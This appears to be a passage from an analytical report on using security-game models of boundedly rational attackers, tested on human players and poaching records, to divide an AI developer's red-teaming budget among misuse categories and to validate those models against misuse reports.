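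The ARROW paper describes a routine based on this idea for drones that survey wildlife. The defender computes the minimax-regret plan and the payoffs under which it would regret that plan most. For those payoffs, it compares how much each target contributes to the defender's result under the current plan and under the best plan. The drone then flies over a group of neighbouring targets where the two differ most, and the defender narrows the payoff intervals. The defender repeats these steps until it runs out of money or the remaining regret is acceptable. In simulations with 25 targets and five flights, where each flight halved the uncertainty, this reduced regret significantly more than choosing flight paths at random.

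The plan that assumes a weapons value of 20 has its largest regret, 0.38, if the true value is 30. In that case, weapons contribute 0.48 to expected harm under this plan and 0.03 under the best one, while fraud and intrusion contribute slightly less under this plan than under the best one. The developer should therefore investigate weapons first.

Value of information answers the question in terms of average harm. It compares the best plan made without knowing a payoff with the plans the developer would make if it learned the payoff first:

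$$\min_x \mathbb{E}\,[J(x;\theta)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_x J(x;\theta)\Big].$$

Suppose the gain from a success in one category is equally likely to be the original estimate, half as much more or half as much less, while the other gains are known. With the noisy attacker at λ = 1, the results are:

| Unknown gain | Possible values | Average harm without knowing | Average harm if known first | Value of knowing |
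|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 5, 10, 15 | 0.586 | 0.551 | 0.035 |
| Intrusion | 6, 12, 18 | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.029 |
| Weapons | 10, 20, 30 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.051 |

The attacker's gain from a weapons attack is the most valuable to learn because it changes the allocation more than the gain from fraud does. The time allocated to weapons rises from half a week if a success is worth 10 to 4.6 weeks if it is worth 30. The gain from fraud has a larger effect on the forecast, though. Under the four-and-four plan, expected harm ranges from 0.50 to 0.78 depending on the gain from fraud, but only from 0.53 to 0.60 depending on the gain from weapons.

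In the example, an extra week of testing lowers average harm by about 0.03, so learning the attacker's exact gain from weapons would be worth roughly one and a half to two extra weeks of testing. Under the assumed prior, no study of this payoff could be worth more than that, because interviews and experiments will only narrow the range. On the same assumptions, a month of research on weapons attackers' motives would be a poor use of the red team's time, but a few days of expert interviews might be worthwhile.

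In practice, the percentage range for weapons would probably be much wider than the range for fraud, not equal to it as assumed. A developer can check its estimate of fraudsters' gains against thousands of cases but may have almost none for weapons. A wider range would usually make the information more valuable, but the information would also be harder to obtain, because the experts would have little more evidence than the developer does.

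## How well have these models predicted attackers' choices?

Even with accurate payoffs, an allocation can fail if attackers don't choose as the model assumes. Researchers have tested quantal response and competing models mostly on people playing simple online games for small payments, and later on records of real poaching. Most of this work comes from one research group. Milind Tambe, who co-wrote the proposal to use security games for AI oversight, is an author of all the main studies, so independent replication would be valuable.

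### The guards and treasures game

Yang and colleagues modelled their game on Los Angeles International Airport, with one gate for each of its eight terminals. Three guards protected the gates, and the player didn't know where they were. The player saw each gate's chance of having a guard, the reward for getting through and the penalty for getting caught, then opened one gate. In one version, the first gate had a 59% chance of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so opening it was worth $0.41 \times 8 - 0.59 \times 3 \approx 1.5$ points on average.

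The researchers first set the models' parameters using data from 80 people who played 35 versions of the game. The best-fitting λ was 0.55, while data from an earlier experiment gave 0.76. New players then faced 70 versions, with seven sets of payoffs and ten guard plans for each set. At least 80 people played each version. They earned 50 cents plus a cent per point, and the average bonus was $1.45.

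In 67% of choices, players did not open the gate with the highest expected payoff. Prospect theory did no better, with 71% of choices differing from its prediction. Quantal response names the same most likely gate as perfect rationality, so it also missed 67%. It was much better at predicting how choices would spread across the gates. If $q_i$ is the predicted share for gate $i$ and $\hat q_i$ the actual share, the researchers measured the error as

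$$\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i-\hat q_i)^2}.$$

This error was about 0.22 for quantal response, 0.76 for perfect rationality and 0.81 for prospect theory. Some of that gap was inevitable, because the other two models have no noise and so each predicts that every player will open the same gate. The result is good evidence that a model needs noise, but weak evidence on whether prospect theory correctly describes people's attitudes to losses.

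Guard plans based on quantal response also protected the gates significantly better than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in six of the seven sets of payoffs, and better than maximin in all seven. They beat the plan based on prospect theory in all seven when it used standard parameters, and in six when it used parameters fitted to the game.

Players were drawn to lightly guarded gates, even those with small rewards. The researchers therefore tried a variant of quantal response that gives extra weight to the least guarded gate, and compared it with the ordinary version on four new sets of payoffs. In two of them, an attack on the least guarded gate did the defender a lot of damage, and more than 10% of players chose that gate under plans based on the ordinary version. Plans based on the variant guarded it more heavily and did significantly better. In the other two, an attack there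 did little damage, and the plans performed about equally well. If misusers behave similarly, a category that the developer has visibly neglected could attract more attempts than its expected payoff suggests.

### MATCH and the reply from SUQR

Pita and colleagues tested quantal response against MATCH, the method that limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes without modelling them. They thought earlier experiments had covered too few sets of payoffs, so they selected 100 from 1,000 random ones. The two methods produced nearly identical plans for some of these sets and very different plans for others. In total, 363 people played 8,823 games across the new sets and four older ones. MATCH did significantly better in 42 of the 100 new sets and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52.

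They also checked whether players' choices could plausibly have come from the quantal response forecast. A chi-squared test, which compares predicted and observed counts, rejected the forecast in 83 of the 100 sets. Even in the other 17, the plan based on the forecast won only three times.

The value of λ might have been wrong, so the researchers refitted it separately for 15 of the games MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. When 41 people played against the new plans, MATCH was still significantly better in eight games and never significantly worse. Because MATCH had already won these games, the results don't show how much refitting would help in general. But the test rejected the quantal response forecast in all 15, even with a λ fitted to each game, which suggests that the amount of noise wasn't the only problem.

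Nguyen and colleagues thought the problem was expected payoff, so they kept the noise but replaced expected payoff with SUQR's weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty. On the 100 sets of payoffs from the MATCH experiment, the choices were consistent with SUQR's forecast in 51%, compared with 8% for quantal response. The earlier paper had reported 17% for quantal response with nearly the same λ, and the reason for the difference is unclear, but SUQR did much better than either figure. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to the formula didn't help, as the choices were consistent with that version's forecast in 44% of the sets.

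The 51% is the share of games in which the test found no significant difference between SUQR's forecast and what players did, not the share of choices that SUQR predicted correctly. With only a few dozen players per game, the test could miss moderate errors.

One of Yang and colleagues' games shows how the two models differ. It had two gates that each offered a reward of 1, with penalties of 3 and 10. Three of the guard plans left both gates almost unguarded, so players had little chance of incurring either penalty and the expected payoffs were nearly equal. Under these plans, players chose the gate with the smaller penalty 46 times and the other 25 times. SUQR predicts this preference because it counts the penalty even when there is no guard. The evidence is only suggestive, since players preferred the gate with the larger penalty under one of the three plans.

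### What 547 people did

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether SUQR led to better guard plans. Across all their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. The main comparison used 22 sets of payoffs, chosen so that the competing plans would differ clearly. At least 45 online workers played each game, and the same people faced both plans in each comparison.

The SUQR plan had a better average result than MATCH in 16 of the 22 sets. The table counts only statistically significant differences.

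| Players and game | Plan compared with SUQR's | SUQR better | No clear difference | SUQR worse |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with SUQR's weights | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with β tuned | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Online workers, 8 gates | MATCH with both changes | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
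| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Perfect rationality | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | MATCH, with SUQR's old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | MATCH, with SUQR's new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

MATCH improved considerably when it measured an attacker's mistakes with SUQR's weights. The researchers also used SUQR to choose MATCH's β, and with both changes MATCH came close to the SUQR plan. Much of SUQR's original advantage therefore seems to come from its better description of what players want, which a cautious method such as MATCH can also use.

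The experts were 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. When one gate was worth a point more than another, an expert was about 2.5 times as likely to choose it, and an online worker about 2.2 times. The experts still made enough imperfect choices that planning for perfectly rational attackers did worse than SUQR in all 22 sets, and significantly worse in 19. SUQR's lead over MATCH was smaller against the experts, perhaps partly because its weights came from online workers.

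Nguyen and colleagues estimated new weights for the experts, and again for a larger game with 24 gates and nine guards:

| Players and game | Weight on coverage | Weight on reward | Weight on penalty | Fall in a gate's odds if coverage rises by 10 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online workers, 8 gates | −9.85 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | −11.0 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 3.0-fold |
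| Online workers, 24 gates | −15.29 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 4.6-fold |

Larger weights mean that players' choices depend more strongly on what they see. All three weights were larger for the experts and in the 24-gate game. The weights kept the same order of importance, but the weight on penalties more than doubled in both cases.

The researchers had too little access to the experts to test the new weights on them, but they could test the weights in the larger game. Re-estimating the weights from 388 choices raised SUQR's significant wins over MATCH from 8 to 11 and cut its losses from 3 to 1. A developer could similarly start with weights from one model or group of users, but should expect to replace them when the options change.

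Players in these games had to open a gate, so the experiments can show how people spread their attacks, but not how many would give up if every gate became unattractive. The value of testing in the eight-week example depends partly on attackers who make no attempt, and none of these results supports the forecast for that group.

### Opportunistic crime

Abbasi and colleagues studied people who could change their plans as they went. In their online game, 167 players travelled around a metro system with six stations and two patrolling officers. Players collected stars at any station without an officer. If an officer was there, they got nothing but faced no penalty. They then chose where to go next. They knew how much time officers spent at each station on average, but could see an officer only on arrival.

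The fitted λ was only 0.36, though the payoffs in this game had a different scale from those in the gate game. On choices set aside for testing, the total error of the quantal response forecast was 79% of the total it was predicting, compared with 86% for perfect rationality. SUQR reduced the error to 71–74%, depending on the version, by also counting features such as the distance to the next station. The best combination of SUQR and prospect theory still had an error of 68%, and its gain over SUQR wasn't statistically significant.

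Players underweighted low chances of meeting an officer and overweighted higher ones, the opposite of what standard prospect theory predicts. With one set of fitted parameters, they treated a 5% chance as about 3% and a 40% chance as about 64%. If misusers perceive the chance of failure in the same way, making a category moderately difficult could deter more of them than the true odds suggest, while making an easy category slightly harder might go unnoticed.

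### Attackers who learn

Misusers can return after a failed attempt, but players in the gate game made separate choices and learned their results only at the end, or too late to study a fixed opponent. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues had the same people play a poaching game in five rounds over several weeks. Players placed a snare in one of 25 areas of a park, nine of which had a ranger. About 38 people completed all five rounds of a typical experiment.

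In the first round, the rangers followed a maximin plan because the researchers had no data yet. After each round, the researchers fitted a model to the players' choices and used it to plan the next patrols. When they fitted ordinary SUQR to the first round, the weight on coverage was positive, which implied that poachers preferred areas with more patrols. The best response to such poachers would be a fixed patrol that left many areas permanently open.

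The researchers attributed the problem to SUQR's assumption that people perceive probabilities accurately, and adding distorted probabilities solved it. The patrol plan may also have contributed. Maximin puts more rangers where there are more animals, so players who go after animals can look as if they are going after rangers. In the same fit, the weight on the poacher's reward was negative, which is also implausible and would be consistent with the fit not separating the effect of animals from the effect of rangers. AI misuse data could have a similar problem if a developer always puts its strongest safeguards on the categories that misusers value most.

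Players learned from their results. On average, 75% of those who had succeeded attacked a similar area in the next round, compared with 52% of those who had failed. SHARP, the model of learning attackers, includes this effect. It also gives past results less influence in the early rounds, when players have seen only a narrow range of defences.

That caution made a large difference. In the second round, plans based on any model other than SHARP did significantly worse than continuing with maximin. On one park layout, a SUQR plan with distorted probabilities earned the defender −5.26 points, compared with −0.18 for maximin and −0.10 for SHARP. On another layout, the same SUQR model overtook maximin but took all five rounds to make up its early losses. SHARP did better than the other models throughout.

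The losses came from trusting a fitted model too soon. A developer with a year of misuse reports, all collected under the same safeguards, is in much the same position as the rangers after round one, however many reports it has. The developer would be safer moving part of its testing budget and seeing how misusers respond before moving the rest.

*Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) extended the work to wildlife security experts at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia, and SHARP again did better than the other models. A reinforcement learning model, which adjusts choices according to past rewards, performed poorly compared with SHARP. Although the experts know far more about poaching than online workers do, they were still making their choices in a game.

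### Predicting real poachers

The patrol-planning system PAWS, which rangers have used in Southeast Asia, originally relied on SUQR. Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, argued that this model wrongly assumed that rangers found every sign of poaching, that they knew how many poachers there were, and that poaching in one period was unrelated to poaching in the next.

CAPTURE separates the chance of an attack from the chance that rangers detect it. If $a$ is the chance that poachers attack an area, $c$ the chance that rangers patrol it and $d$ the chance that a patrol finds an existing snare, rangers report poaching there with probability

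$$a \times c \times d.$$

Suppose two areas each have a 40% chance of an attack, but rangers patrol one 80% of the time and the other 20%, and find half of the snares where they patrol. They have a 16% chance of reporting poaching in the first area and a 4% chance in the second, so the first wrongly appears four times as likely to be attacked. A developer that monitors fraud much more closely than intrusion could similarly misjudge which is more common.

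In tests on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, CAPTURE was more accurate than earlier models. It estimates the chance of an attack separately for each area, so it doesn't require knowing how many poachers there are. But this also means that adding patrols in one area doesn't raise the predicted risk elsewhere in the same period. Such a model can find areas at risk without predicting this displacement, which caused the most trouble in the eight-week example.

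A simpler approach soon did better. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on 13 years of records from the same park. Its system, INTERCEPT, combines decision trees, which sort areas through a series of questions, such as whether a road is nearby or animals are plentiful. By the paper's measure, INTERCEPT predicted attacks 3.5 times as well as CAPTURE. CAPTURE sometimes rated an attack almost certain in 80% of the park, took hours to train on a computing cluster, and was hard for rangers to interpret.

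Rangers then used INTERCEPT for a month and found about ten times as many signs of illegal activity as the historical average. They discovered a poached elephant and confiscated a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares before poachers could set them. This was an important practical success, but the increase over past averages could have come from better predictions, more thorough searching or a change in poaching.

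Later tests made stronger comparisons by sending rangers to areas with both high and low predicted risk. In Uganda, rangers found twelve times as many signs of snaring per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. In Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in December 2018, rangers found no poaching in the low-risk areas, despite a comparable effort there. The predictions in these tests came from general machine learning instead of a quantal response model of the poacher.

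Machine learning's success in parks may not carry over to dividing a red-teaming budget. INTERCEPT had thousands of areas to learn from, with detailed information about each, while a developer may have ten threat categories and almost no weapons cases. Decision trees might be more useful within a category, for example to predict which accounts are running scams. To divide the budget among categories, the developer still has to assume something about how misusers respond to a change they haven't yet seen.

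### Language models and attackers who use them

The experiments above tested human players without AI assistance, so applying the results to attackers who use AI agents is conjecture. So is the assumption that a language model can stand in for human attackers.

Researchers can fit λ to a language model's choices in the same way as to a person's. But the result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. If the model gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$ and answers immediately with one option, it chooses that option with probability

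$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. This is the logit formula again. Halving the temperature doubles the fitted λ, even though the model's scores haven't changed. The relationship is less simple if the model reasons before answering, but a λ from a language model still means little unless the researcher reports the settings.

Asking one model many times also isn't equivalent to asking many attackers. The simulated cybersecurity experts described earlier gave less varied estimates than the human experts. If simulated attackers also varied less than real ones, they could leave out the rare person who strongly prefers a weapons attack, and that person may account for much of the expected harm.

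An AI agent could help a human attacker choose more carefully, for instance by comparing costs and chances of success. In the model this would raise λ. The agent could also let the attacker make more attempts. These changes have very different effects in the untested eight-week example, if each attempt is an independent choice with the same payoffs as before:

| Attacker | Expected harm per attacker | Chance of at least one weapons attempt |
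|---|---:|---:|
| λ = 1, one attempt | 3.0 | 1.3% |
| λ = 2, one attempt | 1.1 | 0.03% |
| λ = 1, ten attempts | 29.7 | 12% |
| λ = 2, ten attempts | 10.7 | 0.3% |

More careful choices reduce harm in this example, but an attacker whose λ doubled would need only three attempts to cause as much harm as before. As a rough guide to the effect of a smaller improvement, the intelligence experts' λ was 18% higher than the online workers'. A similar increase in the example would lower expected harm from 3.0 to about 2.2, and making a third more attempts would cancel that reduction.

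An agent might not remove all the noise, because even if it followed instructions, it would still pursue motives the developer can't see. A developer could also mistake a change in payoffs, such as a cheaper attack, for a change in λ.

If attempts took little enough time and effort, attackers might not have to choose among categories. A perfectly rational attacker with time for both fraud and intrusion would attempt both, because both have positive payoffs, and would cause an expected harm of 5.5 instead of 0.5. Making fraud harder would no longer push this attacker towards intrusion, which they would attempt anyway. Four weeks of testing on intrusion would then be enough to make it not worth attempting, and would lower expected harm to 0.5. A developer should look for signs that the same accounts attempt several kinds of misuse, because a model in which each attacker picks one option would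 overstate how much these attackers shift from one kind to another.

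## How can such a model be validated for AI misuse?

The people in these experiments opened imaginary gates or set imaginary snares, so a developer would still have to test a choice model on misuse of its own systems. The easiest test is whether the model fits past misuse reports. A harder test is whether it predicts attempts that weren't used to fit it, especially after the safeguards change. The developer would use the model to divide a red-teaming budget, so the most important test is whether the resulting allocation leaves less harm than a simpler one would.

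### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

A model can predict attackers' choices well and still lead to a bad allocation. Suppose attackers in the eight-week example follow quantal response at λ = 1, and two analysts forecast their choices before any testing. A common score for a forecast is the average of $-\ln q$ over all attackers, where $q$ is the probability the forecast gave to the option each attacker chose, and lower scores are better.

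| | Fraud | Intrusion | Weapons | No attempt | Score | Harm left by the resulting plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual choices | 71% | 26% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.706 | 0.51 |
| Forecast A | 55% | 42% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.764 | 0.51 |
| Forecast B | 72% | 27% | 0.009% | 1.3% | 0.758 | 2.8 |

Forecast B has the better score, although its figure for weapons is almost 150 times too low. Weapons attempts are so rare that the mistake hardly affects the average. But a developer who trusted forecast B and attributed the low figure to a low gain from weapons attacks would spend only about half a week on weapons. That plan leaves nearly as much harm as no testing. Forecast A is 16 percentage points off on fraud but leads to a plan practically as good as the best one.

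In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues measured how often better prediction goes with better defence, which they call predictive reliability. For each game, they took several models of the attacker and recorded both each model's error in predicting people's choices and how well the defence plan based on it did when people played against it. They then calculated the correlation between the two across the models, which is negative if better prediction goes with better defence. Predictive reliability is the percentage of these correlations below −0.7.

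The first test used data from the gate game with 24 gates to compare quantal response with SUQR. Predictive reliability was 91% using each model's largest error and 85% using its average error. With only two models, every correlation is either −1 or +1, so half would pass by chance. The result is encouraging, but the comparisons come from only 11 rounds of the game. Each round was scored on three sets of choices but provides only one case in which one plan defended better than the other.

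The second experiment used network games, which resemble smuggling. Players travelled through a network of points to one of three destinations, worth 3, 5 or 8 points, while the defender blocked some links at random. The analysis covered 394people, each of whom played on 15 networks. The researchers tested quantal response, SUQR, and versions of SUQR that also counted a path's length and how well connected its points were. Predictive reliability was only 22% to 24%, depending on how they measured the error.

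These figures exaggerate the difference between the two games. Most of the network comparisons involved six models, and six pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would produce a correlation below −0.7 only about 6% of the time. A moderate correlation also counts as a failure. Predictive accuracy in the network games was therefore probably of some use as a guide to defence, but a defender who chose the most accurate model could easily have got a poor plan.

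One possible cause is a lack of data, since the models learned from 33 choices per network, compared with 330 in the gate game. But Ford and colleagues found that most models' errors had levelled off by 33 choices in the networks they checked. They looked instead at the number of distinct options the players had faced, which they call the exposed attack surface. Paths with the same reward and the same risk of getting caught count as one option.

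The first set of training data came from people playing against maximin plans, which tend to make every path to a destination equally risky. It had 50 distinct choices across the 15 networks, and 11 of the networks had only three, one for each destination. The second set came from people playing against plans based on a version of SUQR and had 86 distinct choices. Models trained on the second set had about twice the predictive reliability, although the two sets were about the same total size. This makes sense because people's choices among equally risky paths can't show how much they care about risk.

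The doubling is weaker evidence than it sounds. There were only two training sets, with four models trained on the first and three on the second. By luck alone, unrelated scores would pass as strongly correlated about 15% of the time with four models and 25% with three, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer models.

AI misuse shares features with both games. A list of ten threat categories resembles a row of gates. As in the network games, an intruder has to complete several steps (get past the safeguards, obtain working malware and then break into a network), and there may be several ways to do each. As long as a developer's safeguards stay the same, its misuse reports will probably contain few distinct choices, like the poorer of the two training sets. Until there is evidence from AI misuse itself, a developer shouldn't assume that its most accurate model will give the best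 allocation.

### Training the model on the decision

*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) proposes training the attacker model to produce good defence plans instead of accurate predictions. It gives an example with one guard and three targets, worth 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to a perfectly rational attacker. The best plan divides the guard's time equally between the first two. A defender who wrongly estimates the values at 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still arrives at that plan, so the error does not weaken the defence.

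In game-focused learning, the computer repeats the following steps for each past game:

1. It predicts the attacks.
2. It finds the best defence against the predicted attacks.
3. It estimates how real attackers would have responded to that defence.
4. It adjusts the model to improve the estimated result.

The third step is difficult because the records show only how attackers responded to the defence in use at the time. The method gets around this by assuming that attackers follow SUQR, so that the logarithm of target $i$'s share of attacks is

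$$\ln q_i = w x_i + \phi_i + \text{constant},$$

where $x_i$ is the target's coverage and $\phi_i$ is everything else that makes it attractive. If the defender already knows $w$, the effect of coverage, it can subtract $w x_i$ from the logarithm of the observed share to get $\phi_i$, and then insert any other level of coverage. Learning $w$ in the first place requires data from more than one defence.

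Perrault and colleagues tested game-focused learning on people's choices in the gate game, using 44 games with eight gates and 44 with 24. It gave better defence plans than the usual approach in most settings, even though its prediction error was 2–20% higher. The improvement was statistically significant with 24 gates and borderline with eight. In simulations, game-focused learning made smaller errors on the targets that mattered most to the defender and larger errors on the others. The usual approach caught up in the simulations as the amount of data grew, because its predictions became accurate for all targets, including the most important ones.

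Perrault and colleagues scored these plans with a SUQR model fitted to people's choices in the test games, rather than by testing them on new players. If SUQR mispredicts how people respond to a new defence, the scores are wrong too. For AI misuse, training on harm would also give most weight to weapons, where a developer has the fewest cases, and one misclassified report could change the whole plan. A developer can still compare models on the plans they produce as well as on their forecasts.

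### How much data is enough

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, calculated how many observed attacks are enough to learn a model of the attacker. They used a framework called PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". The aim is a model whose average score is within α of the best possible model of its kind, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a general form of SUQR, in which each of $T$ targets has its own attractiveness, the sufficient number of attacks grows in proportion to

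$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left[\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + T\ln\frac{T}{\alpha}\right].$$

Halving the permitted error takes more than four times as many attacks, and doubling the number of targets takes about twice as many or slightly more. Standard SUQR, which uses the same few weights for every target, needs even less data as targets are added.

They also studied a much more flexible model, which assumes only that small changes in the defence cause small changes in attackers' choices. For $T$ targets, its data requirement includes the term $T^{T+1}/\alpha^T$. Going from four targets to eight raises $T^{T+1}$ from about 1,000 to 134 million. These formulas describe worst-case guarantees and leave out constant factors, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many reports it needs. But they suggest that a developer with limited data should choose a simple model.

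Simple models are sometimes less accurate than flexible ones. The flexible model predicted the number of attacks in each area better than SUQR did on records of 655 poaching attacks in Uganda in 2012, though SUQR did better on a smaller set of choices from an online game. The researchers estimated that two more years of records would reduce one measure of SUQR's error in Uganda only from 1.8 to 1.64.

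The most useful result for a developer is about the variety of the data. To guarantee a good defence plan, Sinha and colleagues had to assume that the records include many defences close to the best one and many close to the one the model recommends. If all the records come from a single defence, a model can predict the response to that defence perfectly and still be wrong about every other. Sinha and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the low predictive reliability in the network games. A developer would probably learn more from a few hundred reports from each of five different sets of safeguards than from several thousand from one.

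### Whether the data could ever prove the model wrong

A more basic problem is that quantal response can fit any pattern of choices, as Haile and colleagues proved. They point out that their proof also holds for a single person choosing alone, so the problem applies to the one-sided version used in security games.

A construction from *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) shows how this can happen. Suppose attackers can choose only between fraud, worth 4, and intrusion, worth 3. They value fraud correctly, but their error for intrusion is +2 for 90% of attackers and −18 for the other 10%, which averages zero. Intrusion then seems to be worth 5 to 90% of attackers, so they choose it even though it is worth less than fraud. Other percentages would produce any other split. If a developer allows errors like these, no misuse report can count against its model,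 and the developer can't infer anything about attackers' payoffs from a single set of shares.

The answer is to restrict the errors before looking at the data, as the logit formula does. Goeree and colleagues suggest weaker conditions that many other formulas also satisfy:

- Every option has some chance of being chosen.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs.
- An option becomes more popular if its payoff rises and the others stay the same.
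- Better options are more popular than worse ones.

In one two-player game, these conditions alone ruled out five-sixths of the possible outcomes. If a developer knew the payoffs of four options, all with different payoffs, the last condition would allow only one of the 24 possible rankings of the options' shares.

Haile and colleagues consider comparisons between games the most promising kind of test. Suppose the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change, and the options are ranked from the largest rise in payoff to the largest fall. Then the share of choices going to the first option can't fall, and neither can the combined share of the first two, the first three and so on.

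Four weeks of testing on intrusion and four on weapons would lower an attacker's payoff by 3 for intrusion and 5 for weapons, and leave fraud and no attempt unchanged. If attackers notice these changes, neither the share who choose fraud nor the share who make no attempt should fall, and the share who choose weapons should not rise. These predictions don't depend on the logit formula or a value for λ. The logit formula adds the stricter prediction that the odds between fraud and no attempt stay exactly the same.

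However, the distribution of people's errors may change when payoffs change. Haile and colleagues cite one experiment in which a single distribution explained people's choices under different payoffs, but they also cite a formal test that rejected this assumption and a comparison of several games in which it predicted poorly. Researchers often estimate a new λ for each version of a game, which makes the model look better than it would in use. A developer has to choose an allocation before it sees how attackers respond, so it should set λ in advance and score the forecast with that value.

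### What misuse records can show

Public reports on AI misuse describe individual cases in detail but don't show how often people choose each kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons. It describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical, so counting them would mostly measure what the investigators found interesting. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are about scams, covert influence operations and the targeting of an individual or group, and none are about weapons. That could mean nobody tried, nobody was caught, or OpenAI chose not to publish the case.

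A larger dataset from Anthropic covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It could help show how intruders behave. But it covers only one category of misuse and leaves out everyone who escaped detection, so it can't show how attackers choose between intrusion and fraud.

Detection effort affects all of these records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's sources as detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Finding one case can also lead to others. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much broader operation. A category with more investigators will therefore tend to have more recorded cases, even if attackers are no more interested in it.

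Uneven detection can cause a large error in the estimate of λ. Of 1,000 attackers at λ = 1 in the untested example, 712 attempt fraud, 262 intrusion and 13 weapons. If the developer detects 10% of the fraud, 20% of the intrusions and half of the weapons attempts, it records about 71, 52 and 7. Estimating λ from the recorded odds of fraud against intrusion would then give about 0.3, and using fraud against weapons would give about 0.6, both well below the true value of 1. To correct the counts, the developer could ask red-teamers to imitate each kind of misuse on the live system and measure how many attempts its monitoring catches, although real misusers may hide better.

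It's also unclear what to count. Anthropic describes one French-speaking operator who collected stolen credentials for break-ins and also ran a shop for stolen payment cards. Recording this person under only intrusion or only fraud would omit the other activity, but the choice model assumes that each attacker picks one option. In another case, an attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account holder wasn't the attacker. Evidence of success can also mislead. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI found that the operators had tried to take credit for activity they weren't responsible for.

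Some displacement is invisible to any single company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly appear to use several AI models. If intrusion attempts fall after a developer improves its safeguards, the attackers may have given up or moved to a competitor. Developers already share intelligence about particular groups, and they could distinguish these two cases by also pooling their counts of attempts in each misuse category.

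Better records won't solve the problem for the most severe categories. Even if the developer observed 1,000 attackers under the four-and-four plan, caught every attempt and found none involving weapons, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true share would be 0.3%. At that share, weapons would contribute 0.15 to expected harm. The model's forecast is about 0.01%, which contributes less than 0.01. These observations would be consistent with both shares, so the part of the forecast that matters most for severe harm will still depend on expert judgement.

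### A test before and after a new safeguard

Developers improve their safeguards regularly, and each improvement is a chance to test the model. Suppose the developer in the example is about to spend four weeks on intrusion. Before it starts, it writes down what several theories predict for every 1,000 potential attackers:

| Choice | Before | Quantal response, λ = 1 | Intruders give up or leave | Attackers don't notice |
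|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 712 | 948 | 712 | 712 |
| Intrusion | 262 | 17 | 17 | 262 |
| Weapons | 13 | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| No attempt on this system | 13 | 17 | 258 | 13 |

The number of fraud attempts would distinguish quantal response from the theory that intruders leave. Both predict a fall in intrusion, but only quantal response predicts that fraud attempts rise by a third. This is the displacement that made fraud testing look harmful in the earlier calculations, so a developer should check for it before leaving fraud weakly defended. The predicted rise in weapons attempts, from 13 to 17, is too small to distinguish from chance.

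Imperfect detection does less damage to this test than to a count of current misuse. If $N_f$ and $N_n$ are the recorded numbers of fraud and intrusion attempts, the test can use the change in

$$\ln\frac{N_f}{N_n}.$$

If the detection rate in each category stays constant, it adds the same amount to this logarithm before and after the new safeguard, so it cancels out of the comparison. In the table, quantal response predicts that the logarithm rises from 1 to 4, and this rise of 3 equals λ times the fall of 3 in the payoff from intrusion. However, a new safeguard often detects misuse as well as blocking it, which can change the detection rates. To avoid this problem, the developer could keep the old monitoring system running alongside the new one and use only the old one for the comparison.

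Misuse also changes for unrelated reasons, such as a popular new scam or growth in the number of users. The developer can allow for this by introducing the safeguard on one model first and comparing its misuse trend with that of a similar model that gets the safeguard later. Attackers may move between the two models, so the developer should also check total misuse across both. Randomly assigning the safeguard to individual accounts would be less reliable, because a blocked attacker can open another account.

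The developer should then score the forecast without refitting the model, and compare that score with the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that each category keeps its current share. One success could be luck, but if the model did better than the rule over several changes in different categories, the developer would have good evidence that it predicts displacement among common kinds of misuse.

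Testing whether the allocation reduces harm is harder, because the developer never sees what would have happened under another plan. The developer could harden copies of an AI model under different plans and have outside testers choose which categories to attack, with harmless tasks replacing the severe ones. One plan should split the budget evenly. The developer would set the rewards and costs and offer testers a small payment for making no attempt. Although this experiment wouldn't show what real misusers want, it would show whether people respond to real AI safeguards as the attacker model predicts, including whether they give up, which the gate experiments couldn't test.

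### Attackers who break the model's assumptions

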